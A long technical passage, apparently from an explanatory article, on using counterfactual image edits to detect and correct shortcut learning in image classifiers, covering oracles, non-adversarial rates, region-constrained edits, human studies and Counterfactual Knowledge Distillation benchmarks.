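Backgrounds in photographs can work the same way. Suppose that water birds and land birds are equally common, and that 95% of water birds but only 5% of land birds appear over water. Seeing water then multiplies the odds of "water bird" by 19. Now suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird over water, and the bird's shape favours "land bird" by 10 to 1. If shape and background are unrelated within each class, the combined odds are 19 to 10 for "water bird", a probability of 66%. "Water bird" is therefore the best available answer, as long as new photographs come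 from the same places.

At a lake where land birds and water birds are equally likely to appear over water, the background doesn't help tell them apart. The same bird is now a land bird with 91% probability, and a classifier that still multiplies the odds of a water bird by 19 mislabels it. A counterfactual edit that replaces the water with grass looks the same in both places and flips the same label. It can show that the classifier relies on water, but not whether the correlation will hold where someone uses the classifier.

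The water is a shortcut in both places, because it doesn't make a bird a water bird. Whether relying on it is a fault depends on how the classifier is used. A wildlife survey with fixed cameras might accept the occasional error, but an app for travellers should not depend on the scenery. Similarly, a video classifier that recognises swimming from the pool may be good enough for sorting holiday clips, but it would be useless in an alarm that has to distinguish a swimmer from someone who has stopped moving.

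Relying on a stable correlation may still be unacceptable if the exceptions matter most. In the bird example, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time but would misclassify every land bird over water. If a similar classifier missed a serious disease in every patient without the usual risk factors, its high average accuracy would do little to make up for those errors.

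Class features are harder to distinguish from shortcuts in medical images, because the image often doesn't show what defines the class. Doctors confirm melanoma by examining tissue under a microscope, so even a dark, irregular lesion in a photograph is only evidence of it. The brown spots that DeGrave and colleagues found in their edited skin images are weaker evidence, since they may reflect past sun exposure. They could reasonably inform an estimate of a patient's overall risk. But if a dermatologist has already considered the patient's sun exposure and wants a separate opinion on the lesion, a classifier that also uses the spots would count the same evidence twice.

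## Tests that tell a class feature from a shortcut

Whether a bird classifier should use the water in the background depends on where people use the classifier, but they first need to know whether it does. If an edit that swaps water for grass flips the label, that suggests the classifier uses the background but doesn't prove it. Researchers can check in several ways, and the easiest is to look at what the edited picture shows.

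### Judging the edited picture

A person can act as the oracle for a handful of edits, but can easily miss a bolder watermark in the corner of the image while looking at the mouth. Delzer and Bender show a map of the pixel differences beside each pair of images, which makes such a change hard to overlook.

When there are thousands of edits to check, the oracle has to be a network trained on data without the shortcut. In the study that introduced SCE, Bender and colleagues used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They trained the classifier on a subset in which every malignant sample came from one hospital and every benign sample from another. They trained the oracle on the full collection, which has no such link. The oracle estimates both whether the tissue is malignant and which hospital it came from, so it can show how much an edit changed each.

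Their oracle for faces was weaker. It was trained on CelebA to predict the dataset's 40 annotated attributes, and because blond men are rare in CelebA, it may have confused hair colour with gender. In the later DiDAE study, Bender and colleagues fine-tuned an oracle on equal numbers of each combination of hair colour and gender, until its accuracy exceeded 90% in every group. They acknowledge that this oracle favours DiDAE, because the annotations used to train it also defined the directions in which DiDAE edits faces.

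An oracle with 90% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the edits it labels "true" if true counterfactuals are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 edits really change the class, and the oracle is right 90% of the time on both these edits and the rest. It labels 9 of the 10 "true", but it also labels 19 of the other 190 "true", so about two thirds of its "true" labels are wrong. Its accuracy on edited images could be below 90% if it was trained only on real ones.

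### Changing the cue and the class feature separately

Even a perfect oracle only judges what the picture shows. To find out what the classifier uses, a researcher can change the suspected cue and the class feature independently and compare all four combinations. For the classifier with the score $2c+6s$, where $c$ is the smile and $s$ the watermark, they are:

| Mouth | Watermark | Score | Confidence in "smiling" |
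|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | Faint | −8 | 0.03% |
| Smiling | Faint | −4 | 1.8% |
| Not smiling | Bold | 4 | 98.2% |
| Smiling | Bold | 8 | 99.97% |

The two middle rows expose the shortcut, because the cues disagree there and the classifier follows the watermark.

Comparing scores is better than comparing confidences, because confidence hardly moves near 0% and 100%, even when the score changes a lot. Adding the watermark raises the score by 12 and adding a smile raises it by 4, so the watermark's effect is three times as large. Measured by confidence, the watermark's effect appears 55 times as large, because it adds 98 percentage points and the smile adds only 1.8.

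The four scores also show whether the cues work together. Writing $S(c,s)$ for the score, the interaction is

$$S(1,1)-S(1,-1)-S(-1,1)+S(-1,-1)$$

The interaction here is $8-(-4)-4+(-8)=0$, so each cue has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Suppose another classifier scores 4 when it detects both a smile and a bold watermark, and −4 otherwise. Its interaction is 8. Starting from an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, changing either cue alone has no effect, so someone who tested only those two edits would conclude that the classifier used neither cue.

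Real datasets rarely contain enough images with unusual combinations of class and shortcut, and they don't record what a correct edit should change. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) therefore adds a black dot to chest X-rays, as DeCoDEx does. This provides all four combinations of class and dot, but only for a shortcut that the researchers invented.

### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

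A pacemaker is a real shortcut for an enlarged heart, because many heart patients have one. Drawing it in or out by hand is difficult, so Weng and colleagues use FastDiME for it:

1. They train a separate network to detect the pacemaker.
2. FastDiME follows that network's gradient to remove the pacemaker from an X-ray, or to add one, while a mask restricts the edit to a small area.
3. They run the suspected classifier on the original and on the edited X-ray, and compare its confidence in the disease.

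The edit is made without using the suspected classifier, so it can't be optimized to exploit that classifier's weaknesses. A change in the classifier's confidence is therefore independent evidence, unlike the high confidence that an ordinary counterfactual search is designed to produce.

To check the procedure, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a known amount of bias. In the most biased version, every image with the target label also contained the shortcut. In the others, 75% or 50% did, and the 50% version was fully balanced. The X-rays came from two large collections, CheXpert and NIH, the skin images from ISIC 2018 and the faces from CelebA. The table gives the average size of the change in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, when FastDiME added or removed the shortcut:

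| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change shrinks with the bias in all four cases, as it should. But these figures ignore the direction of each change, so random disturbances add up instead of cancelling out. The 0.12 for the balanced heart classifier therefore doesn't mean it relies on pacemakers.

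Signed averages, which keep the direction of each change, are more informative. For the most biased heart classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered confidence by an average of 0.40, and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the balanced classifier, neither edit changed average confidence by more than 0.02. In the 75% version, removal lowered confidence by 0.14. This clear effect is easy to miss in the table, where the value is 0.15 for the 75% version and 0.12 for the balanced classifier.

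The direction of the change in confidence can also reveal a faulty edit. In the balanced face data, removing a smile lowered confidence in the age label by 0.09, but adding one also lowered it, by 0.04. If the classifier relied on the smile, the two edits should move confidence in opposite directions, so at least part of the change probably came from something else the edits altered.

A simpler check is to test the classifier on balanced data. The most biased heart classifier scored 0.98 on data with the same bias and 0.58 on balanced data. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Weng and colleagues note that such a drop doesn't identify the shortcut. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry text markers, either could have caused the drop. Removing only the pacemaker tests its effect separately from that of the text markers,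 and it needs no diagnosis for the new images.

However, the generator may have learned the same correlation and so may remove signs of heart disease along with the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the pacemaker detector only on patients with the disease, but some edits still changed more than intended. The procedure also leaves out half of the four-way comparison, because it never changes the heart while keeping the pacemaker. It can show that a classifier uses pacemakers, but not how well the classifier recognises an enlarged heart.

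*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) adds a random control made without a generator. It trains classifiers for fluid around the lungs at ten levels of correlation between the fluid and the view, which is the position from which the X-ray was taken. It compares their predictions on the original image, an edit that changes the view, and the control. If the control shifts the predictions as much as the edit does, the change of view probably didn't cause the shift. This control can't reveal side effects that only the generator produces. Detecting those would take an unguided reconstruction like the one in LD-ViCE.

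### Confining the edit to one region

Researchers who lack a detector for a suspected cue may still be able to point to it in the picture and confine the edit to that region. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that edits without this limit are close to impossible to interpret. In their example, an existing method turns the label of a photographed jay into "bulbul" by changing the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have flipped the label.

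They require the edited image $x'$ to satisfy two conditions:

$$\arg\max_{k} f(k\mid x')=y' \quad\text{and}\quad (1-R)\odot x'=(1-R)\odot x$$

Under the first condition, the classifier's top label must be the target class $y'$. In the second, $R$ is 1 for pixels that may change and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so pixels where $R$ is 0 keep their values from the original $x$.

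Their method, RCSB, treats the region as a gap and fills it using a generator trained to restore partly masked photographs. The classifier's gradient steers the filling towards the target class. Like FastDiME, RCSB computes this gradient on an estimate of the finished picture. It can start from a partly noised version of the original content instead of an empty gap, which preserves more of that content.

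There are three ways to choose the region. RCSB can measure how strongly each pixel influences the prediction, add up the values within small squares and keep the highest-scoring squares. A segmentation model can outline an object from its name. Or the user can paint the region by hand. To simulate arbitrary choices by users, Sobieski and colleagues also tried randomly assigned shapes. These are the flip rates for three pairs of ImageNet classes:

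| Editable region | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential squares, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| The animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shapes, 10–20% of the image | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

The last row, which Sobieski and colleagues present as a sign of versatility, also makes a flip harder to interpret. If edits to randomly placed shapes flip the label about nine times in ten, a flip inside a chosen region is weak evidence that the classifier normally relies on that region. The simple score $2c+6s$ is misleading here, because editing only the mouth could never flip that label. In a photograph, the generator can flip the label by drawing part of the target animal in the edited region or leaving a faint pattern there.

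They also write that the constraint lets one state "with certainty" which part of the bird the new prediction is based on. This is right about location, since unchanged pixels can't have caused the flip. But a bird's head has a colour, a shape and a texture, and RCSB may change all of them at once, so the flip doesn't show which one mattered. The new head may also flip the label only in combination with the unchanged branch.

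Comparing edits to different regions is more informative than a single flip. In a photograph of a cat, changing either the paws or the snout was enough to change the label to "tiger". In a photograph of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini changed the label to "zucchini", although the other cucumber remained. A researcher looking for a shortcut can also keep the object unchanged and allow changes only in its surroundings. If the label still flips, the edit is a false counterfactual, unless the generator has added an object of the target class to the background.

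Like SCE's lock, regions are no help when two features share the same pixels.

### Checking what an edit changed

Many current image editors follow a written instruction and may change anything in the picture. Work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, relies on such editors and so has to check the edited images. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture and have it explain its answer. Another model picks out the visual details cited in the explanation, an editor alters one of them, and the first model answers again. In one case, the model cited a racket's strings. After the editor replaced them with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

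Before scoring an answer, their program checks where the picture changed. It outlines the target object, adds a small margin to get a mask $M$, and aligns the two images so that a slight shift doesn't count as a change. It sets $\Delta(p)=1$ for each pixel $p$ whose colour, edges or local structure changed noticeably, and 0 otherwise. Then it computes the changed share inside and outside the mask:

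$$r_{\text{in}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\Delta(p),\qquad r_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{|\overline M|}\sum_{p\notin M}\Delta(p)$$

An edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30%. The program retries each failed edit once. About a fifth pass on the retry, and the program discards the rest.

These limits are loose when the object is small. If the mask covers 50,000 pixels of a million-pixel picture, an edit could pass with just over 5,000 changed pixels inside the mask and almost 285,000 outside it. The check still agreed well with people. On 128 edits, it matched one annotator's judgement of validity 115 times and the other's 122 times, while the two annotators agreed with each other 111 times.

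The check finds where pixels changed, but not what they now show. An editor that turns a red traffic light green might also change the lamp's shape, and both changes would fall inside the mask. DiDAE's re-encoding finds what changed but not where, so the two checks would work well together.

A model can pass the test without changing its answer. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and an edit removes the headlights, it should still recognise the car but stop citing the headlights. By this standard, the best of six models, all now outdated, was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which responded consistently to 60% of the edits. The others did so for between 44% and 57%. The score depends on the model that extracts the details and judges the answers. Replacing that model lowered Gemini's score by six to eight points, while replacing the image editor changed it by only about one.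 Ding and colleagues caution that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency, and doesn't prove that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

### Does the flip carry over to another model?

None of these checks rules out that an edit found by searching exploits a weak spot of one particular network. Running a second network on the finished edit can expose this. In the SCE study, Bender and colleagues trained a new network, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the original classifier's outputs. They call the share of flips that also work on this distilled copy the non-adversarial rate:

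$$\text{NA}=\frac{\text{edits that flip both the classifier and the copy}}{\text{edits that flip the classifier}}$$

They compared SCE with DiME, ACE and FastDiME on three datasets with a known shortcut:

- **Tagged faces:** a copyright-style tag in the lower right corner of CelebA photographs usually accompanies a smile. The tag varies little in appearance and position, which makes it easier to learn than the mouth.
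- **Square:** the shortcut is the brightness of the background, which usually matches that of the small square. Each image has only four properties, the two brightness values and the square's horizontal and vertical position, so the researchers can measure every change exactly.
- **Camelyon17:** the hospital predicts whether the tissue is malignant.

A second measure, the dominant rate, compares what the edits change with what the classifier mainly uses. $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the classifier follows the stronger of two cues when they disagree. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the edits mainly change that cue:

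$$\text{DR}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

If a classifier follows the background in 90% of conflicts but only 45% of the edits mainly change the background, the dominant rate is 50%. A value near 100% is best. A value above 100% means that the edits mainly change the stronger cue more often than the classifier follows it.

The fifth column of the table is the flip rate times the non-adversarial rate, which gives the share of all attempts that flipped both networks.

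| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both | Dominant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 70.0% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 74.7% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 86.6% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.7% |
| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% | 36.7% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
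| | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 103.9% |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 2.1% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 53.0% | 64.8% |

On the tagged faces, DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those flips also changed the copy's label. Most of them apparently depended on details of one network. On faces without the tag, 91% of DiME's "smiling" flips transferred, so a good score on one classifier does little to predict the score on another.

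On Camelyon17, DiME ranks first and SCE last by flip rate alone. When only flips that carry over are counted, SCE ranks first, but it leads FastDiME by only 6.5 points. ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate on Square is based only on the few attempts in which it flipped the label.

The dominant rate needs the same care because it only reflects which cue changed more, and even a barely visible change to the tag can be the larger one. DiME scored 74.7% on tagged faces, but few of those flips carried over. On Square, its rate was zero, so someone relying on its edits would have missed the background shortcut.

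An experiment on Square supports the non-adversarial rate as a measure. Removing the generator from SCE should produce more adversarial edits, and when Bender and colleagues did this, the rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. But the comparison between methods probably favours SCE, because its search already follows one distilled copy of the classifier and the test uses another. SCE's lead was also smaller on tagged faces with a different type of network, a vision transformer, where 63.9% of its flips carried over compared with 54.6% for ACE.

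An edit that fails to flip the copy's label may still affect both networks in the same way. Suppose an edit lifts the mouth and raises the original network's score to 0.3, just past the boundary. If the copy's score is 0.5 lower both before and after the edit, its label doesn't flip. Comparing how far each network's score moved would avoid this problem.

### When a meaningless edit passes

In the later DiDAE study, Bender and colleagues themselves warn of a more serious weakness, which is that a pattern without any visible meaning can fool every network trained on the same data. An edit that adds such a pattern would get a perfect non-adversarial rate. If it also fooled the oracle, it could score well on the oracle-based measures. Faint patterns that really occur in the data, like those Ilyas and colleagues found, could transfer between networks in this way.

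They suspect this happened with SCE. On a blond-hair classifier, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE. But when they drew 16 faces at random and showed every attempt, SCE had often flipped the label with masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. They therefore want readers to look at unselected examples, and give most weight to whether the edits help retrain the classifier.

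A shortcut also carries over to a distilled copy, because the copy learns to imitate the original, shortcut included. All of SCE's flips on the tagged faces did so, and most of those edits mainly changed the tag. To separate a shortcut from a class feature, the second network must have learned without the shortcut, which makes it an oracle. Using both kinds of network narrows down the explanation:

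| Distilled copy | Oracle | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't flip | Doesn't flip | A weak spot of the original network, or an edit that barely crossed the boundary |
| Flips | Doesn't flip | A shortcut, or a faint pattern that similar networks share |
| Flips | Flips | A class feature, perhaps together with a shortcut |
| Doesn't flip | Flips | A visible change of class that the original network hardly uses, plus a weak spot |

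Classifiers trained on other labels can help identify what an edit changed. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) edits a face to change a classifier's prediction for one attribute, then measures how predictions for other attributes change. Edits that changed the "pointy nose" prediction moved the "big nose" prediction in the opposite direction, as expected. The "rosy cheeks" prediction often moved with "pointy nose" for no obvious reason, so that correlation is probably spurious.

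The paper also tests the method on a smile classifier deliberately biased towards arched eyebrows. Edits for that classifier changed the output of the eyebrow classifier, but edits for the ordinary smile classifier did not. However, the classifiers used to identify cues may also rely on shortcuts. For example, a "rosy cheeks" classifier that responds to make-up would point to the wrong cue.

### Looking for the same change in many images

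A shortcut should produce similar changes across images, while a weak spot tends to differ from one image to the next. SCE therefore collects the directions of its edits across the whole dataset, groups similar ones and ranks each group by the length of its average. That average is longer when the directions agree, because scattered directions cancel out.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, show why counting flips isn't enough. They built Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal out of eight blocks. One pair of legs points inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". The program can change any property of a picture while leaving the others alone, so no edit has side effects. They trained a classifier on biased pictures and measured how it responded to each property:

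| Changed property | Label flipped | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in the classifier's score explained by a straight-line dependence on the property. Bending the body flipped the label almost as often as changing the block shape did, but in no consistent direction. The classifier has learned to associate round blocks with one of the animals, whereas it is just a little unstable when the body bends. A list of successful flips would not show this difference.

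A detail that appears in every edit may come from the generator rather than the classifier. If hands appear in edits towards "tench", checking whether they also appear in edits towards other fish helps identify the source.

The training data can then show where the cue came from. In the kicking example, this means comparing the share of kicking clips that show someone stepping back with the share of other clips that do. If the shares were 60% and 3%, a step back would multiply the odds of "kicking" by 20, but at 60% and 55% it would barely change the odds, and the classifier would gain little from learning it.

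Such a count shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the classifier learned it. Weng and colleagues make this criticism of tools that search datasets for possible shortcuts. The count can also rank the cues wrongly. In the Two4Two pictures, block shape correlated more visibly with the class than colour did, but mostly where the legs already made the class clear. Colour was informative where the legs were ambiguous, and the classifier relied on it more than on block shape. The count would therefore be better if it covered only examples in which the class feature is unclear.

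### Can people spot the shortcut?

An edit may reveal a shortcut without anyone noticing it. Sixt and colleagues tested this with 240 participants, all of whom had an academic degree and watched training videos first. They had to decide which of five properties mattered to the Two4Two classifier. One group saw counterfactual edits, each as a row of pictures that gradually changed from one label to the other. A second group saw 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by how certain the classifier was. After excluding careless answers and misunderstandings, the researchers compared 62 people in the first group with 71 in the second:

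| Property | Correct with sorted pictures | Correct with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. The edits did help people find the colour shortcut, which many missed in the sorted pictures, but they also led some to suspect the background. A third group, which saw highlighted image regions for automatically discovered concepts, got about 32% right, worse than guessing.

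The mistakes about the background can be traced to a faint change that the edits made to it. Sixt and colleagues measured what the edits had changed with another network, trained on unbiased pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position moved by 0.66 on average and the background by only 0.045. Twenty-one people mentioned the background change, and 12 of them took it to mean that the background mattered. The change could not have come from a separate generator, because the classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its own internal features back into a picture.

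Many people expected a relevant property to fit every picture, so a single blue Stretchy convinced them that colour was irrelevant, and most of them missed the colour shortcut. People who thought in terms of "more likely" handled exceptions better. Shortcuts rarely hold for every picture, so reviewers of edits should expect counterexamples.

The task was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because participants knew which five properties to consider. A developer investigating a real classifier isn't given a list that includes properties such as "another person steps back". Weng and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues suggesting that explanations may be ineffective when the user doesn't already suspect the shortcut.

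Later studies with people have mostly tested other things. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, specialists could hardly tell the edits from real images. The dermatologists who compared edited skin lesions could not be scored, because no right answer was known. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues still listed a blinded human study of edits from different methods as future work.

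Even people who notice a shortcut may not reject the model. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

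## Using the edits to retrain the classifier

A developer who decides that a biased classifier is unfit for use can try to correct it with the same edits that exposed the bias. If a bolder watermark flips unsmiling faces to "smiling", the developer adds those edited faces to the training data with the label "not smiling" and trains the classifier further. A watermark doesn't help predict the label in test photographs where watermarks and smiles are unrelated, so if retraining raises accuracy on those photographs, the original classifier had probably been using the watermark.

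The final measurement uses real photographs that no search has altered, so it is less likely to mislead than a flip rate. But it only gives evidence about whether the classifier relies on a feature such as a watermark. The developer already decided that a watermark isn't part of a smile when they labelled the edits and chose the test photographs, and higher accuracy can't show that this decision was right.

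Bender and colleagues, for example, retrained the fireboat classifier with the planted water-jet shortcut, mainly to stop it relying on the jet. Its accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on photographs with one. The photographs without a jet had more room for improvement, but retraining also removed a larger share of the errors on them (71% against 42%), as expected if the jet was the problem.

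### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

The method behind this repair is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced. It needs a trained classifier, its training images, a method for making counterfactual edits and an oracle, here called the teacher. One round goes as follows:

1. For each training image, the editing method searches for a change that flips the classifier's label.
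2. The teacher compares the edited image with the original and decides whether it is a true or a false counterfactual.
3. The developer adds the false counterfactuals to the training data under their original label and discards the true ones.
4. The developer trains the classifier further on the enlarged dataset, or trains a new one from scratch.

The next round starts from the corrected classifier, whose edits may expose a different shortcut.

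False counterfactuals are useful because they supply the combinations that the data lack. In the watermark data of Delzer and Bender, the 800 training images contain only eight unsmiling faces with a bold watermark and eight smiling faces with a faint one. Suppose that every face in the two large groups yields one edit that changes only the watermark:

| Combination | Original images | With false counterfactuals |
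|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, faint watermark | 392 | 392 |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 8 | 400 |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 8 | 400 |
| Smiling, bold watermark | 392 | 392 |

Before, 98% of the faces with a bold watermark were smiling. Now about half are, and the watermark no longer predicts the label.

Delzer and Bender discard the true counterfactuals because they tend to belong to the groups that are already large. If a classifier responds only to the watermark, any edit that flips its label must change the watermark. A true counterfactual also changes the mouth, so it turns an unsmiling face with a faint watermark into a smiling face with a bold one, and there are already 392 of those.

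This argument is weaker for a classifier that uses both cues. An edit that changes only the mouth may flip its label, producing a smiling face with a faint watermark, which is one of the rare combinations. Discarding such images loses some useful examples. The original 2023 version of CFKD and the later version by Bender and colleagues both kept them under the target label.

Some false counterfactuals are adversarial edits, so they don't fill a rare combination. Adding them under their original label is a form of adversarial training. Delzer and Bender argue that any false counterfactual is worth adding, since the classifier and the teacher label it differently.

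CFKD can work even when the shortcut matches the label in every training image. Methods that give more weight to rare combinations of shortcut and label can't help in that case, because the training set contains none. An edit can still create the missing images if the generator can draw combinations absent from its training data.

### Feedback accuracy and gain

Feedback accuracy is the share of true counterfactuals among all the edits. If the teacher accepts 150 of 1,000 edits in the first round and 700 of 1,000 after retraining, feedback accuracy rises from 15% to 70%. A developer can calculate it without knowing which images contain the shortcut, or even what the shortcut is.

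Feedback accuracy can be misleading when an editing method changes both cues at once. A teacher who looks for a smile will accept a smiling face with a bold watermark. Feedback accuracy is then high from the start, and CFKD has no false counterfactuals to learn from. This may have happened with DAE, an older method whose edits alter hair and apparent gender together. In the DiDAE study, 95% of DAE's flips on a blond-hair classifier carried over to a distilled copy, but retraining on DAE's edits removed only 5% of the errors on average.

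That last figure is the gain, the share of errors that retraining removes:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}}$$

In most of these studies, $A$ is the average group accuracy, which is the equally weighted mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and shortcut. Increases from 60% to 80% and from 96% to 98% are both gains of 50%. A negative gain means the retrained classifier makes more errors than before. When few errors are left, a tiny change can produce a large gain. The rail-tracks repair had a gain of 21.6%, although the improvement may amount to about one photograph.

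### CFKD against other methods of correction

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting a biased classifier. All four need some or all images to be labeled for whether the shortcut is present.

- **Group DRO** trains the network with extra weight on the combinations where it does worst.
- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of each combination.
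- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** leaves the features alone but penalises the network for responding to that direction.

They used five datasets. Four were 1,000-image subsets of the Square, smiling, blond-hair and Camelyon17 data, each in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has the shortcut but only 2% of the other does, so only one combination of class and shortcut is rare. The fifth dataset, 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, has a naturally occurring shortcut. A classifier should sort the follicles into "primordial" and "growing" by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger, so size also predicts the label.

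For CFKD, the editing method was SCE, with four edits per image. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, and there was only one round. These are the average group accuracies on test images, in percent, with true shortcut labels for the four competitors:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
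| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
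| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine rows and second in two. On the Square data, Delzer and Bender also mapped the classifier's label for every combination of the two brightness values. CFKD changed the symmetric classifier from dividing the images almost entirely by the background to dividing them almost entirely by the small square.

The exception is asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD didn't change average accuracy and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked through the edits and found nothing obviously wrong. They say it is hard to know what a correct edit should look like without expertise in tissue samples, so they had no clear way to fix the problem.

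The comparison somewhat favours CFKD. CFKD got no shortcut labels, but its teacher had learned the same task from balanced data, which the competitors lacked. A developer who had such a network could use it in place of the biased one. Delzer and Bender intend the teacher as a stand-in for a human expert, which is reasonable if an expert could judge the edits equally well. DFR had to reuse training images, usually only 32, and the classifier already labelled nearly all of them correctly. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this left little to learn from them.

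### Validation data with the same shortcut

Developers normally choose a method's settings by comparing accuracy on validation images. If those images contain the same shortcut as the training images, this practice favours settings that preserve the shortcut. The uncorrected classifier for the symmetric Square data scored 97.5% on validation images and 51.1% on the balanced test.

Average group accuracy would be a better guide, but the symmetric validation sets have only two images of each rare combination, so a single image changes its group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, although the sixth layer worked best on the test set. On the follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached 76.6%, while another version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%.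 The more settings a method has, the more likely it is that one of them does well on those few images by luck, and this problem affected RR-ClArC most.

When a dataset has no shortcut labels, the competing methods also depend on recovering them. Delzer and Bender tried to do this with SpRAy, which groups images by the regions that influenced the classifier. It worked well on the Square data. On the smiling faces, only 20% of the images it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there, and on the blond-hair data it produced nothing usable. In Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class, a second shortcut that the researchers hadn't planned.

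CFKD avoids much of this. Delzer and Bender used feedback accuracy to decide when to stop training and also added edits to the validation set. They mostly kept the default settings because a thorough search would have taken too long.

### The DiDAE benchmark

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues used CFKD to compare editing methods. Each method supplied 800 edits for training and 200 for validation in a single round of retraining. Before the teacher judged an edit, a program discarded it if the classifier had already mislabelled the original, if the label hadn't flipped or if the picture looked too unusual. The table gives the gains in percent. Figures with a ± give the average and standard deviation over four runs, and the others come from one run.

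| Editing method | Square | Blond hair | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 12.5 ± 22.2 |
| DiME | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| SCE | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

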